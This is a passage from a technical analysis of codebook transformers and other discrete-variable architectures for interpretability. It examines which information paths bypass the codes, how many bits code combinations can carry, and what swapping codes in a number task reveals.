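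The later TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, as *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes. Its unchosen features therefore contribute nothing, just like unchosen codes. But the chosen features still vary in strength, so the trick of packing three signals into one number still works. The k largest can also include very weak features when an input has only a few strong ones.

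Binary autoencoders close the other half of the channel by allowing only strengths of 0 and 1. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) proposed them in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* because many ordinary autoencoder features are interpretable only when strongly active. Binary features were easier to interpret and more often had a single meaning, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately, and more of them were active extremely often with no clear meaning. When the researchers adjusted the interpretability scores for how often features were active, ordinary autoencoders did slightly better, so closing the channel didn't clearly make the features easier to interpret overall.

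The loss of accuracy may depend on the design. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a different binary autoencoder and found no significant difference in reconstruction error between it and the baselines.

Even a binary autoencoder is usually used to describe a frozen model. That model still computes with its original activations, including the small ones, whereas a codebook layer replaces them.

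## Which paths around the codes stay open

Hard selection stops information from passing through a codebook in small activations, but it doesn't stop information that never enters a codebook. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks only on what the sublayers add to the residual stream, so some information can travel up the stream without passing through any codebook. Which sublayers have codebooks determines what that information can be about. Tamkin and colleagues don't work this out, but it follows from the formula for a transformer block and the position of the codebooks.

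### Codebooks on every attention head

Suppose every attention head has a codebook and the MLPs have none. Each codebook sits just before a fixed matrix that maps the head's output into the stream, so what the heads add at a position depends only on which codes they select there. Let x be the stream at one position as it enters a block, S the codes that the block's heads select at that position, and W(S) the vector that these codes add to the stream. The block computes:

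x_next = x + W(S) + MLP(x + W(S))

The stream at a position depends only on the token there, the position's number, and the codes that heads have selected there so far. This follows by induction over the blocks. Before the first block, the stream is just the token's embedding, plus a position vector in some models. If the claim is true of x, it is also true of x_next, because the formula adds no new information except S, and the MLP acts on one position at a time. The same argument applies to models that run attention and MLP in parallel, where the last term is MLP(x).

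Information about other tokens can reach a position only as codes. If two texts have the same token at the same position, and every head in every block selects the same codes there, the model makes the same prediction for both, apart from rounding error. The heads still use continuous vectors from earlier positions to select their codes, and they weight those vectors in ways the codes don't show, but they pass on only the selected codes.

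This guarantee fails if even one head has no codebook, because that head adds a continuous mixture of vectors from other positions. The guarantee also applies only to the full set of codes. The 24-layer model has 16 heads per layer with eight active codes each, or 3,072 active codes per token. Someone who reads the codes of only one layer, or only the labeled codes, can miss information that arrived through the other codes.

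The codes also don't show what the MLPs compute. In the number task, a head might select a code for "the previous digit was 4" at a position where the current token is 0. The MLP can combine the two and write "the state is 40" to the stream as a continuous vector. A reader could work out the state from the code and the visible token, so no information about the text has bypassed the codes. But no code represents state 40 unless a later head encodes it, and the codes don't reveal whether the MLP computed that state.

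### Codebooks on every MLP

With codebooks on the MLPs and none on the heads, the update becomes:

x_next = x + attention(x) + C(MLP(x + attention(x)))

Here C replaces the MLP's output with a sum of codes. The attention term is a continuous mixture of vectors from other positions. A difference between two texts can enter the residual stream through this term and reach the output without changing any code, so the codes don't limit what information the model can use from the rest of the text.

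This route can support computation as well as copying. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained a small model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. It read alternating letters and numbers and had to output the number that had followed the last letter earlier in the sequence. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The model was perfectly accurate on held-out sequences. In a transformer with codebooks only on its MLPs, the heads could do the same computation without any sign of it in the codes.

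MLP codebooks show everything the MLPs add to the stream, so they suit narrower questions, such as what one MLP contributes when the model recalls a fact. They can't support a claim that the codes capture everything the model uses.

### Codebooks on both

With codebooks on all the heads and all the MLPs, the stream at every depth is a sum:

x = embedding + vectors from the head codes selected so far + MLP codes selected so far

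Apart from fixed bias terms, every vector in this sum comes from a finite list. The embedding comes from the model's vocabulary and everything else comes from a codebook.

Adding codebooks to the MLPs closes no further path between tokens. The token, its position and the head codes already determine the MLP's input, and therefore which MLP codes it selects. The extra codebooks limit what an MLP can write to the stream and make that output readable. In a number-task model with codebooks on both the attention heads and the MLPs, Tamkin and colleagues found a code in the third MLP that is active on the 0 of state 40. With codebooks on the heads alone, that intermediate result might never have appeared as a code.

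This placement also makes the last step of the computation easy to follow. The unembedding is a matrix, so the score for each possible next token is a sum of one term for the embedding and one for each active code. The final layer norm complicates this only slightly, because its rescaling divides all the terms by the same number. One could therefore list exactly how much each active code raised or lowered the score for "fire".

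The computation inside a sublayer is still hard to interpret. The codes show what an attention head or an MLP passes on, but the neurons and attention weights that led to the choice of codes remain continuous.

### The same two words under each placement

"Train" is a word in both French and English. Suppose a model reads either "le train" or "the train" and has to predict the next word. At "train", it can learn the language only from the previous word. A simplified version has a stream of two numbers, one block and no layer norm:

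- The embedding of "train" is (1, 0).
- One head copies a vector from the previous word, which is (2, 0.6) for "le" and (2, −0.6) for "the".
- The MLP turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.
- The head's codebook contains (2, 0) and (0, 2), the MLP's contains (2.5, 0) and (0, 2.5), and k = 1 for both.

Wherever there is a codebook, it selects its first code for both texts. The table gives the final stream at "train".

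| Codebooks on | "le train" | "the train" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (6, 1.2) | (6, −0.6) |
| Head only | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| MLP only | (5.5, 0.6) | (5.5, −0.6) |
| Both | (5.5, 0) | (5.5, 0) |

If only the MLP has a codebook, the second number still indicates the language. The unembedding could use it to predict French words in one case and English words in the other, even though the active code is the same in both. A codebook on the head prevents this because the model can then no longer tell the two languages apart at this position.

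A real model needs information about the language, so training would probably change the codes. If the head's codebook contained (2, 1) and (2, −1), "le" would select the first and "the" the second, and a reader could see the difference. A codebook on the head pushes training toward such codes because the language is lost unless a code represents it. This pressure is much weaker when only the MLP has a codebook, because the information bypasses it.

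### Why accuracy doesn't measure leakage

Tamkin and colleagues compared placements on the number task, again scoring the share of generated steps that the rules permit.

| Codebooks on | k | Codes per codebook | Loss | Permitted steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 96.77 |
| Heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 96.39 |
| Heads and MLPs | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.65 |
| Heads and MLPs | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.32 |
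| Heads and MLPs | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.53 |
| Heads and MLPs | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.82 |

The losses look close together because most of the loss is unavoidable. Even a perfect model can't predict which of the ten permitted successors comes next, and this alone adds about 1.15 to the loss per token.

Codebooks on the heads barely reduce performance here, probably because little information has to move between positions. The model needs only the first digit to identify a state at its second digit. It also needs the previous state, which is one of just 100, to predict the second digit of the next state. A single head with 2,000 codes has more than enough to represent either, and the MLPs are free to combine the information the heads bring in.

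Adding codebooks with k = 1 to the MLPs cuts the share of permitted steps by a third. These codebooks don't block any further route between tokens, so the drop reflects the tighter limit on what the MLPs can write to the residual stream. A shortage of codes seems unlikely to be the cause, since each MLP codebook has 10,000 codes and there are only 100 states and 686 permitted combinations of a state and the next digit. Training may have failed to find a good way to use the codes.

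Raising k to 128 restores nearly all the accuracy, although codebook size also varies between rows, so k may not explain the whole improvement. The higher k also makes the codes much harder to read. The model's stream has 128 dimensions and each block has four heads, so a head's output normally has 32 numbers. At k = 128, a reader would have to interpret 128 active codes instead of those 32 numbers.

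The results on Wikipedia text show that accuracy and leakage do not always change together. The second column of this table is derived above, and the other figures come from Tamkin and colleagues.

| Model | Can context bypass the codes? | Loss | Next-token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | – | 2.41 | 50.52 |
| Codebooks on heads, k = 8 | No | 2.74 | 46.68 |
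| Codebooks on heads, k = 64 | No | 2.55 | 48.44 |
| One codebook per MLP, k = 100 | Yes | 3.03 | 42.47 |
| 16 codebooks per MLP, k = 64 each | Yes | 2.57 | 48.46 |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | – | 2.72 | 46.75 |

The model with one codebook per MLP has the highest loss, even though context can freely bypass its codes. Its codes seem to represent the MLPs' output too poorly for the bypass to compensate. The grouped MLP codebooks and the head codebooks with k = 64 are almost equally accurate, but only the head codebooks prevent information from moving between tokens without passing through the codes.

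The order reverses on children's stories. A one-layer model with MLP codebooks predicted 59.47 percent of tokens correctly, slightly more than the 59.27 percent of the model without codebooks, while head codebooks lowered accuracy to 57.91 percent. Accuracy with MLP codebooks may have held up because the model bypassed them, or because 100 active codes were enough to represent what that single MLP adds.

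As with the training ablations, accuracy can't settle this because it reflects information from every route together. A more direct test would record the codes at one position, change the earlier tokens, and force the recorded codes to stay active. The prediction at that position could not change if all the attention heads had codebooks, but if only the MLPs had them, any change would come from information that bypassed the codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues report no test of this kind.

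Their 24-layer models have codebooks on either the heads or the MLPs, but not both. The topic codes they use to steer what these models write about come from the version with codebooks on the heads and k = 8, so the guarantee about other tokens applies to that version. This version is about as accurate as the ordinary model with 160 million parameters, so by this measure the codebooks reduce accuracy as much as shrinking the network by more than half. They also trained a one-layer story model with codebooks on both, but did not include it in their accuracy table. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy a deep language model would lose with codebooks on every sublayer.

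### A codebook on the stream itself

A designer could also replace the whole residual stream with codes at some depth, so that x_next = C(x). The embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers would then have to pass through the codes. But attention above this layer could still mix information from different positions continuously, so explaining a prediction would require the codes at that position and every earlier one. With codebooks on all the heads, the codes at one position are enough, though they come from every layer.

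Replacing the residual stream with codes is also a stricter constraint, because the codes at that depth must carry all the information about a position that later layers use, including which token is there. Replacing the stream also breaks the direct path that makes deep networks easier to train, which is the reason Tamkin and colleagues give for leaving the stream intact.

Few designs make a network readable by forcing its computation through discrete codes. The Qwen Team's audio network comes close by gradually replacing a middle layer's output with codes, but its purpose is to turn sound into tokens. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) applies vector quantization to features of the residual stream across layers. Removing the concepts it found lowered probe accuracy by up to 93.2 percent, so the codes capture information relevant to the probes'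 tasks. But the method only describes a trained model, which still computes from its original residual stream.

Liu (2025), in *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue*, puts a codebook inside a text classifier, at the input to each block. The block selects a code z for its input x and computes a gate g between 0 and 1. It then adds the weighted code to the input:

x_enhanced = x + g · z

In Liu's example, a headline about a basketball championship activates code 227 in two successive layers, with gates of 0.41 and 0.89. Liu infers from the high second gate that the codes mainly guided the decision to label the headline "Sports". The formula doesn't support this inference, because the gate scales only the code. Even at g = 1, the whole continuous input passes through unchanged, and the classifier could base its decision on that input alone.

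### Transformers with only discrete variables

Even with codebooks on every sublayer, each head and MLP reads one vector in which all the codes are added together. Friedman and colleagues went further in 2023 with Transformer Programs, which they train like ordinary networks and then convert into Python code. The design changes each part of the transformer:

- The stream is a list of separate variables. Each one holds either a category, such as one of eight letters, or a whole number within a fixed range.
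- Each module reads only a few chosen variables and writes its result to a new one, so nothing overwrites or overlaps with anything else.
- A categorical attention head follows a rule that matches each value at the current position to one value elsewhere. It then copies a variable from the nearest matching position. A numerical head counts matches instead.
- An MLP is a lookup table. With two inputs of eight possible values each, it has 64 rows.

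Even the word embeddings are discrete in the larger experiments. For the task of finding names in news articles, each word's embedding consisted of four variables with 32 possible values each. A reader can list the words that share a value, and one such group contains "Australia", "France" and "Spain".

The stream has no continuous variable that could carry hidden information. Real numbers remain only in the weights of the final classifier, which adds up a score for each possible answer. The program also shows which variables each module reads and what rule it applies, whereas a codebook transformer shows only the results.

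These programs work well on small problems. Friedman and colleagues report more than 99 percent accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting up to eight symbols. In finding names, their program scored 76.1 on F1, a standard measure that accounts for both missed names and false alarms, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. Longer inputs and larger vocabularies are much harder for the programs. In the hardest setting the researchers tried, ordinary transformers were more than 50 percentage points more accurate. The researchers attribute this gap more to training than to the design, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find.

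*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) gives an example of this difficulty. During training, each choice starts as a weighted blend of options and gradually narrows to one. Partway through training on addition, the blended version of one model got 90.50 percent of answers fully right. The program extracted from it at the same moment got only 14.16 percent right, even though it was scored on fewer output positions. The model had evidently come to depend on the blends, much as van den Oord and colleagues' decoder learned to exploit quantization that was still soft. Training until the choices had hardened brought the score to 56.12 percent, well below the blended model's peak.

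One response is to let some continuous values back in. Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, mix rule-based attention with attention based on continuous scores:

A = g · A_rule + (1 − g) · A_score

They also allow numerical variables that aren't whole numbers. On a task that requires ranking symbols by frequency, accuracy rose from 76.44 to 80.80 percent while the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894 (each active rule or operation counts as one line). On a counting task called double histogram, accuracy rose from 66.78 to 91.81 percent, but Friedman and colleagues had already reached 98.40 percent with the original design. The random seed may explain much of this difference. When Lee and colleagues trained the original design on that task, the share of fully correct answers ranged from 32.0 to 97.5 percent across seeds. Their own version of the adaptive design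 did worse than the original on frequency ranking, averaging 65 percent token accuracy against 82 percent.

The mixture also has a price for readability. Unless the extraction step rounds g and the new numerical values, they are continuous channels again.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, allow continuous values but make the paths they take discrete. The stream in their Discrete Transformer is a list of separate real numbers. After training, each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually reads just two numbers and outputs one. These functions are simple enough for a search program to find formulas that fit them. For the task of telling whether two binary digits differ, the extracted program simplifies to the exact formula y = a + b − 2ab. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. A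 reader can trace every number's path, although each number could in principle carry more than one signal. But modules with so few inputs may need more layers as the text gets longer, and Zhang and colleagues tested only small models.

A milder version splits the stream by the kind of sublayer that writes to it. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) gives attention one stream and the MLPs another. In a language model with 29 million parameters, the recommended version raised the loss by 2.5 percent, and a stricter one that keeps the attention heads fully independent raised it by 8 percent. The split makes it easier to trace which kind of sublayer supplied a piece of information, but it doesn't make the information itself readable, because both streams are continuous.

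Fully discrete models also allow checks that would be impossible with continuous ones. Lee and colleagues examined a program that counts how often each symbol occurs. It had made no errors on its test sample, but a search for counterexamples found that it failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but had no output label for "7", because none of its training examples had needed one. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained models gave the right answer on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

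A program with no hidden channel can still be too complicated to understand. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one frequency-ranking program should have answered 4, 3, 1 but answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to a variable that correctly held the number of 4s. Before the program used this count, 3 narrowly led 4 for second place, with a score of 15.89 against 15.80. Adding the count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so the program chose 4. The program has 96 attention and MLP components and more than 2,000 lines of code. Lee and colleagues could read every variable and explain this one error, but they did not recover the program's full method for ranking symbols.

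## How much the codes can carry beyond their labels

When every attention head has a codebook, all information about earlier tokens has to pass through the codes. Labels for those codes can still leave out some of this information, because the choice of codes may depend on more than the labels describe. Counting the possible combinations of codes gives an upper limit on how much they could carry. Measuring how much of the information the labels capture requires experiments.

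### Counting the combinations

A codebook layer can produce as many different outputs as there are ways to choose k codes from C. The order of the codes doesn't matter, because the layer adds them together. The capacity in bits is therefore:

capacity = log₂(C choose k), where (C choose k) = C! / (k! · (C − k)!)

With four codes and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, so the capacity is about 2.6 bits. Tamkin and colleagues round up to whole bits and compare codebooks of 10,000 codes with ordinary activations:

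| What the layer passes on | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each | 16,384 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 100 codes | 804 |
| 8 codes | 91 |
| 1 code | 14 |

Tamkin and colleagues write in a summary of their work that a codebook can cut the information in an activation more than a hundredfold while accuracy usually falls by less than 5 percent. The ratio of 16,384 bits to 91 is indeed 180, but it compares one head's codebook with an activation of 1,024 numbers. A head in the 24-layer model outputs only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits, so a codebook with k = 8 reduces its capacity about elevenfold. The single MLP codebook with k = 100 replaces all 1,024 numbers and reduces capacity about twentyfold. The hundredfold figure fits the number task better, because there one 14-bit code replaces an MLP output of 128 numbers, or 2,048 bits.

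### A tight layer in a wide model

Each codebook in a transformer adds its codes to a residual stream that already contains the earlier ones, so their capacities add up. If all information had to pass through one codebook after another, the smallest would limit the whole network. The 24-layer model has 16 heads per layer, so with k = 8 the total capacity is 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits per layer, or 24 × 1,456 = 34,944 bits per token.

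By comparison, picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes less than 16 bits. Tamkin and colleagues finetuned this model on passages of 1,024 tokens, so specifying a whole passage exactly would take less than 16,000 bits. In principle, the 34,944 bits in the codes active at the last token could specify the entire passage twice. The residual stream couldn't hold all of those bits at once, because its 1,024 numbers hold only 16,384 bits at 16 bits each, but that is still enough for one copy.

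Text is also predictable and therefore compressible. The ordinary model's loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia text corresponds to about 3.5 bits per token, so the codes of a single layer could hold about 420 tokens of well-compressed text. There is no sign that the network does anything like this, but the capacity limit alone doesn't prevent the codes from carrying more than their labels.

The other 24-layer models have even more capacity, except for the one with a single codebook per MLP. The total for the grouped MLP codebooks depends on how many codes each codebook has, which Tamkin and colleagues don't give. They write only that each of the 16 chunks has a smaller codebook, which may mean shorter codes, fewer codes or both. The table shows the total for their default of 10,000 codes per codebook and for 625, which is 10,000 divided by 16.

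| Codebooks in the 24-layer model | Bits per codebook | Bits per layer | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per MLP, k = 100 | 804 | 804 | 19,296 |
| One per head, k = 8 | 91 | 1,456 | 34,944 |
| 16 per MLP, k = 64, 625 codes each | 294 | 4,704 | 112,896 |
| 16 per MLP, k = 64, 10,000 codes each | 555 | 8,880 | 213,120 |
| One per head, k = 64 | 555 | 8,880 | 213,120 |

Tamkin and colleagues say codebooks transmit much less than even 4-bit activations. This is true of the codebooks they compare, but the grouped MLP codebooks can transmit more than the 4,096 bits of a 4-bit activation with either codebook size.

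### Why the codes carry less than their capacity

A codebook reaches its capacity only if the network uses every combination of codes equally often. Trained codebooks fall well short of that, partly because many codes are never active. In the number task, the 20 codebooks with k = 1 have a combined capacity of 266 bits, or 167 bits counting only the codes that were active during the evaluation.

Capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of codes, so unused codes reduce it less than proportionally. *CODA* (2025), which proposes a different way to quantize images, reports that nearly half the codes in an ordinary vector quantizer go unused. Losing half the codes reduces capacity by only about one bit per active code. If only 7 percent of the codes in the 24-layer model were used, as in the number task, its heads could still transmit about 23,000 bits per token at k = 8.

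Uneven use of the codes also lowers the amount of information each choice carries. In the one-layer story model, Tamkin and colleagues found that a few codes were active extremely often and many hardly ever, much like the frequencies of words in a language. If, with k = 1, the second most common of 10,000 codes were active half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the most common code would be active on about 10 percent of tokens. Each choice would then carry 9.5 bits on average, instead of the 13.3 bits it would carry if all codes were used equally.

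Tamkin and colleagues also noticed that several places in the network can represent the same piece of information, and a code that only repeats another adds nothing to the total. Nor can the codes at a token carry more information than the text they are computed from. These effects could bring the real total far below 34,944 bits, but Tamkin and colleagues did not measure it.

### Information in combinations of codes

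Tamkin and colleagues contrast two views of how a network represents features. In the first, features are directions, and how far an activation extends along a direction also carries information. In the second, which codebooks follow, features are points, so a code by itself can convey only one yes-or-no fact.

This limit applies to each code separately, while most of a codebook's capacity lies in which codes occur together. Tamkin and colleagues raise the problem themselves: codes 1 and 2 might together represent happiness, while codes 1 and 3 represent cars. They reply that the layer chooses codes by simple similarity, which makes elaborate combinations difficult. A small example shows that similarity still leaves room for them. Take four codes in a plane, called up (0, 1), right (1, 0), down (0, −1) and left (−1, 0), with k = 2 and no layer norm. Suppose these four activations are equally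 common:

| Text | Activation | Active codes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 1) | up, right | (1, 1) |
| French | (−1, −1) | down, left | (−1, −1) |
| English | (−1, 1) | up, left | (−1, 1) |
| English | (1, −1) | down, right | (1, −1) |

Every code is active in half of the French texts and half of the English ones, so no code alone gives any information about the language. Labeling the codes one at a time will therefore not reveal the language, even though each pair of codes fully determines it. A later MLP needs only two neurons to read the language from a pair. One computes x + y and the other −x − y, each with negative results set to zero, and their outputs add up to 2 for French and 0 for English.

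Similarity excludes some pairs. No activation can select both up and down, because moving closer to one means moving away from the other. How much similarity excludes depends on the number of dimensions. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) illustrates the geometry with solid shapes, whose corners can stand for codes. In a tetrahedron, every pair of corners has a direction that singles it out, but in a cube, no direction singles out two opposite corners.

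Research on search engines gives a more precise answer, because many of them work like a codebook layer. They represent documents and queries as vectors and return the k documents most similar to the query. If the codes are the documents and an activation is the query, we can ask how many dimensions are needed for every set of k codes to be the top result for some activation. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents. For k = 8 that is 17 dimensions, and a head in the 24-layer model outputs 64 numbers, so choosing codes by similarity need not rule out any combination of eight.

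The results they cite also imply that at least 2k dimensions are needed, which is 128 for k = 64. The heads with k = 64 and the chunks of the grouped MLP codebooks have only 64 dimensions, so some combinations of their codes can never occur. Their capacities in the table above are therefore somewhat too high.

However, the arrangement in 17 dimensions might be useless in practice. With 10,000 codes, the proof guarantees only that chosen and unchosen codes differ in similarity by about 10⁻⁶⁹, far less than a computer's usual number formats could register. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derive a minimum for a usable gap:

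d ≥ ln(C choose k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

Here d is the number of dimensions, and chosen codes must be at least 2γ more similar to the activation than unchosen ones. For a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 codes, the bound requires at least 27 dimensions at k = 8 and 233 at k = 100. The heads have 64 dimensions and the undivided MLP output has 1,024, so the bound doesn't rule out free combinations in either.

Having the minimum number of dimensions doesn't guarantee that training will find such an arrangement. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly for 100 documents and k = 2, they needed more than 18 dimensions, although their lower bound was 4. Part of that gap comes from their choice of loss, since Bangachev and colleagues succeeded in much smaller dimensions with a different loss. Language-model training also doesn't reward making every combination available. But hiding a feature doesn't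 require every combination, and the French example needed only four.

Similarity-based selection is therefore a weak defence. A better one is that later layers can probably use a feature more easily when it has its own code, so training may favour giving it one, but nobody has shown how strong this effect is in a language model. One could train some probes to predict a feature such as language from individual codes, and others to predict it from the whole set of active codes. If only the second kind succeeded, the information would be in the combinations of codes.

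Tamkin and colleagues also reply that methods based on directions have the same problem. That is a fair answer for someone choosing between methods, but it doesn't show whether the codes are a complete explanation. Their own account of features that come in degrees, such as sentiment, relies on combinations of codes, which a reader would have to interpret together.

Using one code per token would prevent codes from being combined within a layer. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) does this for a frozen language model, assigning each token's internal representation at a chosen layer to the nearest code. But the 24-layer codebook models needed many active codes to predict text well.

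### What single codes mean in the number task

The number task offers the best evidence about what individual codes mean, because Tamkin and colleagues knew which features the model had to represent. In the version with k = 1 and codebooks on the heads and MLPs, they found codes in the last three MLPs that are active on the second digit of a particular state, and codes for a particular digit following a particular state.

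Tamkin and colleagues tested the first group by treating each code as a detector for its state. Precision is the share of a detector's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it detects. For each code, they searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1 percent precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5 percent. They also report that almost every state had its own code, so the result doesn't depend on a few favorable cases. The result excludes codes for which they couldn't identify a pattern.

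A code can respond to more than one state even when the average is 97.1 percent, so Tamkin and colleagues also counted pure codes, which are active for only one state or for only one combination of a state and the next digit. Purity was very high in the first layer they plotted and fell in later ones.

Some of this merging was unavoidable given the number of active codes. The model must handle 100 states and 686 permitted combinations of a state and a following digit, 786 cases in all. The second MLP had 1,027 active codes, enough for each case to have its own. The last MLP had only 247, so each code had to cover more than three cases on average.

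When two states activate the same code, the model's predictions for the next digit are much more alike than for a random pair. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the later layers move from identifying the state to preparing the prediction. If so, a code that looks impure when labeled by its input might have a clear meaning in terms of its output, such as "a 3 or a 7 is likely next". The label "state 40 or state 62" would be accurate but wouldn't explain why the two states share a code.

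Other codes fit no simple label, or fit one that seems useless. Some heads have a code for all states that begin with the same digit, though those states have nothing else in common. Such a code may be an intermediate step in identifying the state, or a by-product of training. The same layer can also represent different things at the first and second digits of a state, so a label derived from one position may not hold at the other.

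### What single codes mean in language models

In ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of the features a model should represent. In the 24-layer model, Tamkin and colleagues found one code for months that follow a preposition, another for names beginning with B, and another for units of area. They also found that a code for fighting in the story model could be active on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". They suspect the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. A person who looks only at the word where the code is active could easily mislabel it.

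They also repeated the comparison with neurons on the 24-layer model. They collected codes that seemed to have simple meanings and wrote a search pattern for each, such as one that matches four-digit years beginning with 2. Against these patterns, the codes averaged more than 30 percent higher precision than the best neurons at the same recall.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the codes, because they wrote the patterns for codes that already looked interpretable. They partly offset this by searching every neuron for the best match. The patterns also miss some examples, such as unlisted countries, so the true precision of both codes and neurons is probably higher than measured. A fairer test would fix a list of features first and then find the best code and the best neuron for each. The result shows that some codes detect simple features better than any neuron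 does, but not how common such codes are.

Most codes in the one-layer models had an understandable meaning, but Tamkin and colleagues report that many codes in larger models did not. They suggest using larger codebooks and looking for codes that are regularly active together, which may jointly represent one feature. Looking for such groups would also test whether combinations of codes carry information. Until someone explains the unclear codes, a person studying the 24-layer model can see all the information that arrives from other tokens but can't say what much of it means.

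### Inconsistent codes in a game-playing agent

*The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) reached a more negative conclusion about a different kind of model, IRIS, an agent that learns to play games by trial and error. IRIS turns each game image into codes from a list of 512, and a transformer learns to predict what happens next from these codes. A decoder can also rebuild the image from them, as in a VQ-VAE.

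The researchers trained IRIS on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and collected 127,434 steps from 714 games. They then used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image most relevant to a chosen part of a network, to make a heatmap for each active code. About 90 percent of the heatmaps were blank. The remaining 205,231 covered 477 of the 512 codes.

If a code stands for water, its heatmaps should highlight water in every image. To check this, Eaton and colleagues cut out the highlighted regions and used ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, to convert each one into a vector. They measured a code's consistency as the average cosine similarity between these vectors and their mean. Most codes scored only slightly higher than randomly chosen regions. A handful were fairly consistent, including codes for stone, grass, water and the numbers in the player's inventory.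 Some codes had several clusters of regions, so a single label wouldn't fit them.

Eaton and colleagues also looked for meaning in pairs of codes. They divided the number of times two codes appeared together by the average number of times each appeared, and the highest ratio was about 18 percent. In the two most closely linked pairs, the highlighted regions were extremely consistent when both codes were present, as expected if the codes had a joint meaning. But one of these pairs appeared in only one game, where successive images look alike anyway, and each pair occurred in only about 0.1 percent of the images.

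They trace the inconsistency to the training objective, which rewards the codes for rebuilding the image together but not for matching one object to one code. The encoder also lets information from the whole image reach every position before the codes are chosen. Much the same is true of a codebook transformer.

The study shows that making a representation discrete doesn't by itself give the codes clear meanings, which fits the many unexplained codes in the 24-layer language model. Its measurements are less certain. They cover only the tenth of heatmaps that weren't blank, and ResNet50 was trained on ordinary images instead of this game's graphics, so it may have rated similar objects as different. The researchers also didn't compare the codes with the agent's neurons, which might have been even less consistent. The results therefore don't contradict the 97.1 percent in the number task, where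 each state was a clearly defined feature that the model needed for its predictions.

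## What changing the codes reveals about copies elsewhere

A code that is active only on state 40 shows when the model has read that state, but the model may not use the code for its prediction. Tamkin and colleagues tested this by replacing active codes during a run. Their results also bear on bypass paths, because if the model needs to know the state and replacing its code hardly changes the prediction, the state must be reaching the output some other way.

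### Swapping one state for another

The swaps use the number task, in which a four-block model reads a random walk through 100 two-digit states, one digit at a time. They use the version with k = 1 and codebooks on every head and MLP, so each codebook has one active code to replace.

Suppose the model has just read the 0 of state 40. The researchers replace the active code in an MLP with one normally active on another state, such as 62, and recompute the rest of the run. The text still contains 40, but if the model relies on the code, it should now predict the first digit of a successor of 62.

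They also swapped codes one token later, when the model has read a state and the first digit of its successor and has to predict the second digit. Different codes represent these state-digit combinations. The task has 1,000 permitted steps and 686 such combinations, so each combination allows only about 1.5 second digits on average, and the correct prediction is much sharper.

To measure the effect, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

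JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) = Σ P · log₂(P / M)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For example, if half the successors of 40 begin with 3 and half with 7, while half the successors of 62 begin with 7 and half with 9, the divergence between the two predictions is 0.5. Tamkin and colleagues rescaled the results so that the divergence before any swap was 1, and averaged over 500 random transitions.

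Swapping the state codes in the MLP layers all at once moved the prediction almost entirely to the new state. Doing the same with codes that combine a state and a digit made the prediction nearly identical to the one for the new combination. Swapping the code in a single MLP, or the codes in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect.

The old state can still have some influence on a prediction with a low score, because the rescaled divergence falls faster than that influence does. In the example above, an equal blend of the old and new distributions scores 0.31, and a blend that is 10 percent old scores only 0.05.

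The tested version also makes permitted steps only 63.65 percent of the time. Among the versions with codebooks on both heads and MLPs, the more accurate ones have a higher k, so several active codes in a single codebook could reflect the same state, and swaps might need to replace more codes.

### Stored copies and rebuilt ones

With codebooks on every sublayer, the residual stream is a sum of the embedding, the head codes and the MLP codes. This makes it possible to list where the old state could survive a swap. The codes for whole states are in the second, third and fourth MLPs. Suppose a researcher swaps only the code in the third MLP, from 40 to 62:

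- **A stored copy.** The second MLP has already added its own code for 40 to the stream, where the fourth MLP and the unembedding can still read it.
- **Rebuilding.** The fourth MLP can work out the state again from the current digit, 0, and a head code for "the previous digit was 4". It then selects its code for 40 as if nothing had happened.

Stored copies can outweigh a single swap even if every code matters equally. Suppose 40 leads to the digit 3 and 62 leads to the digit 9, and each of the three MLP codes adds 2 to the score for its state's digit. If these are the only two possible digits and no layer rebuilds anything, the softmax gives the following probabilities:

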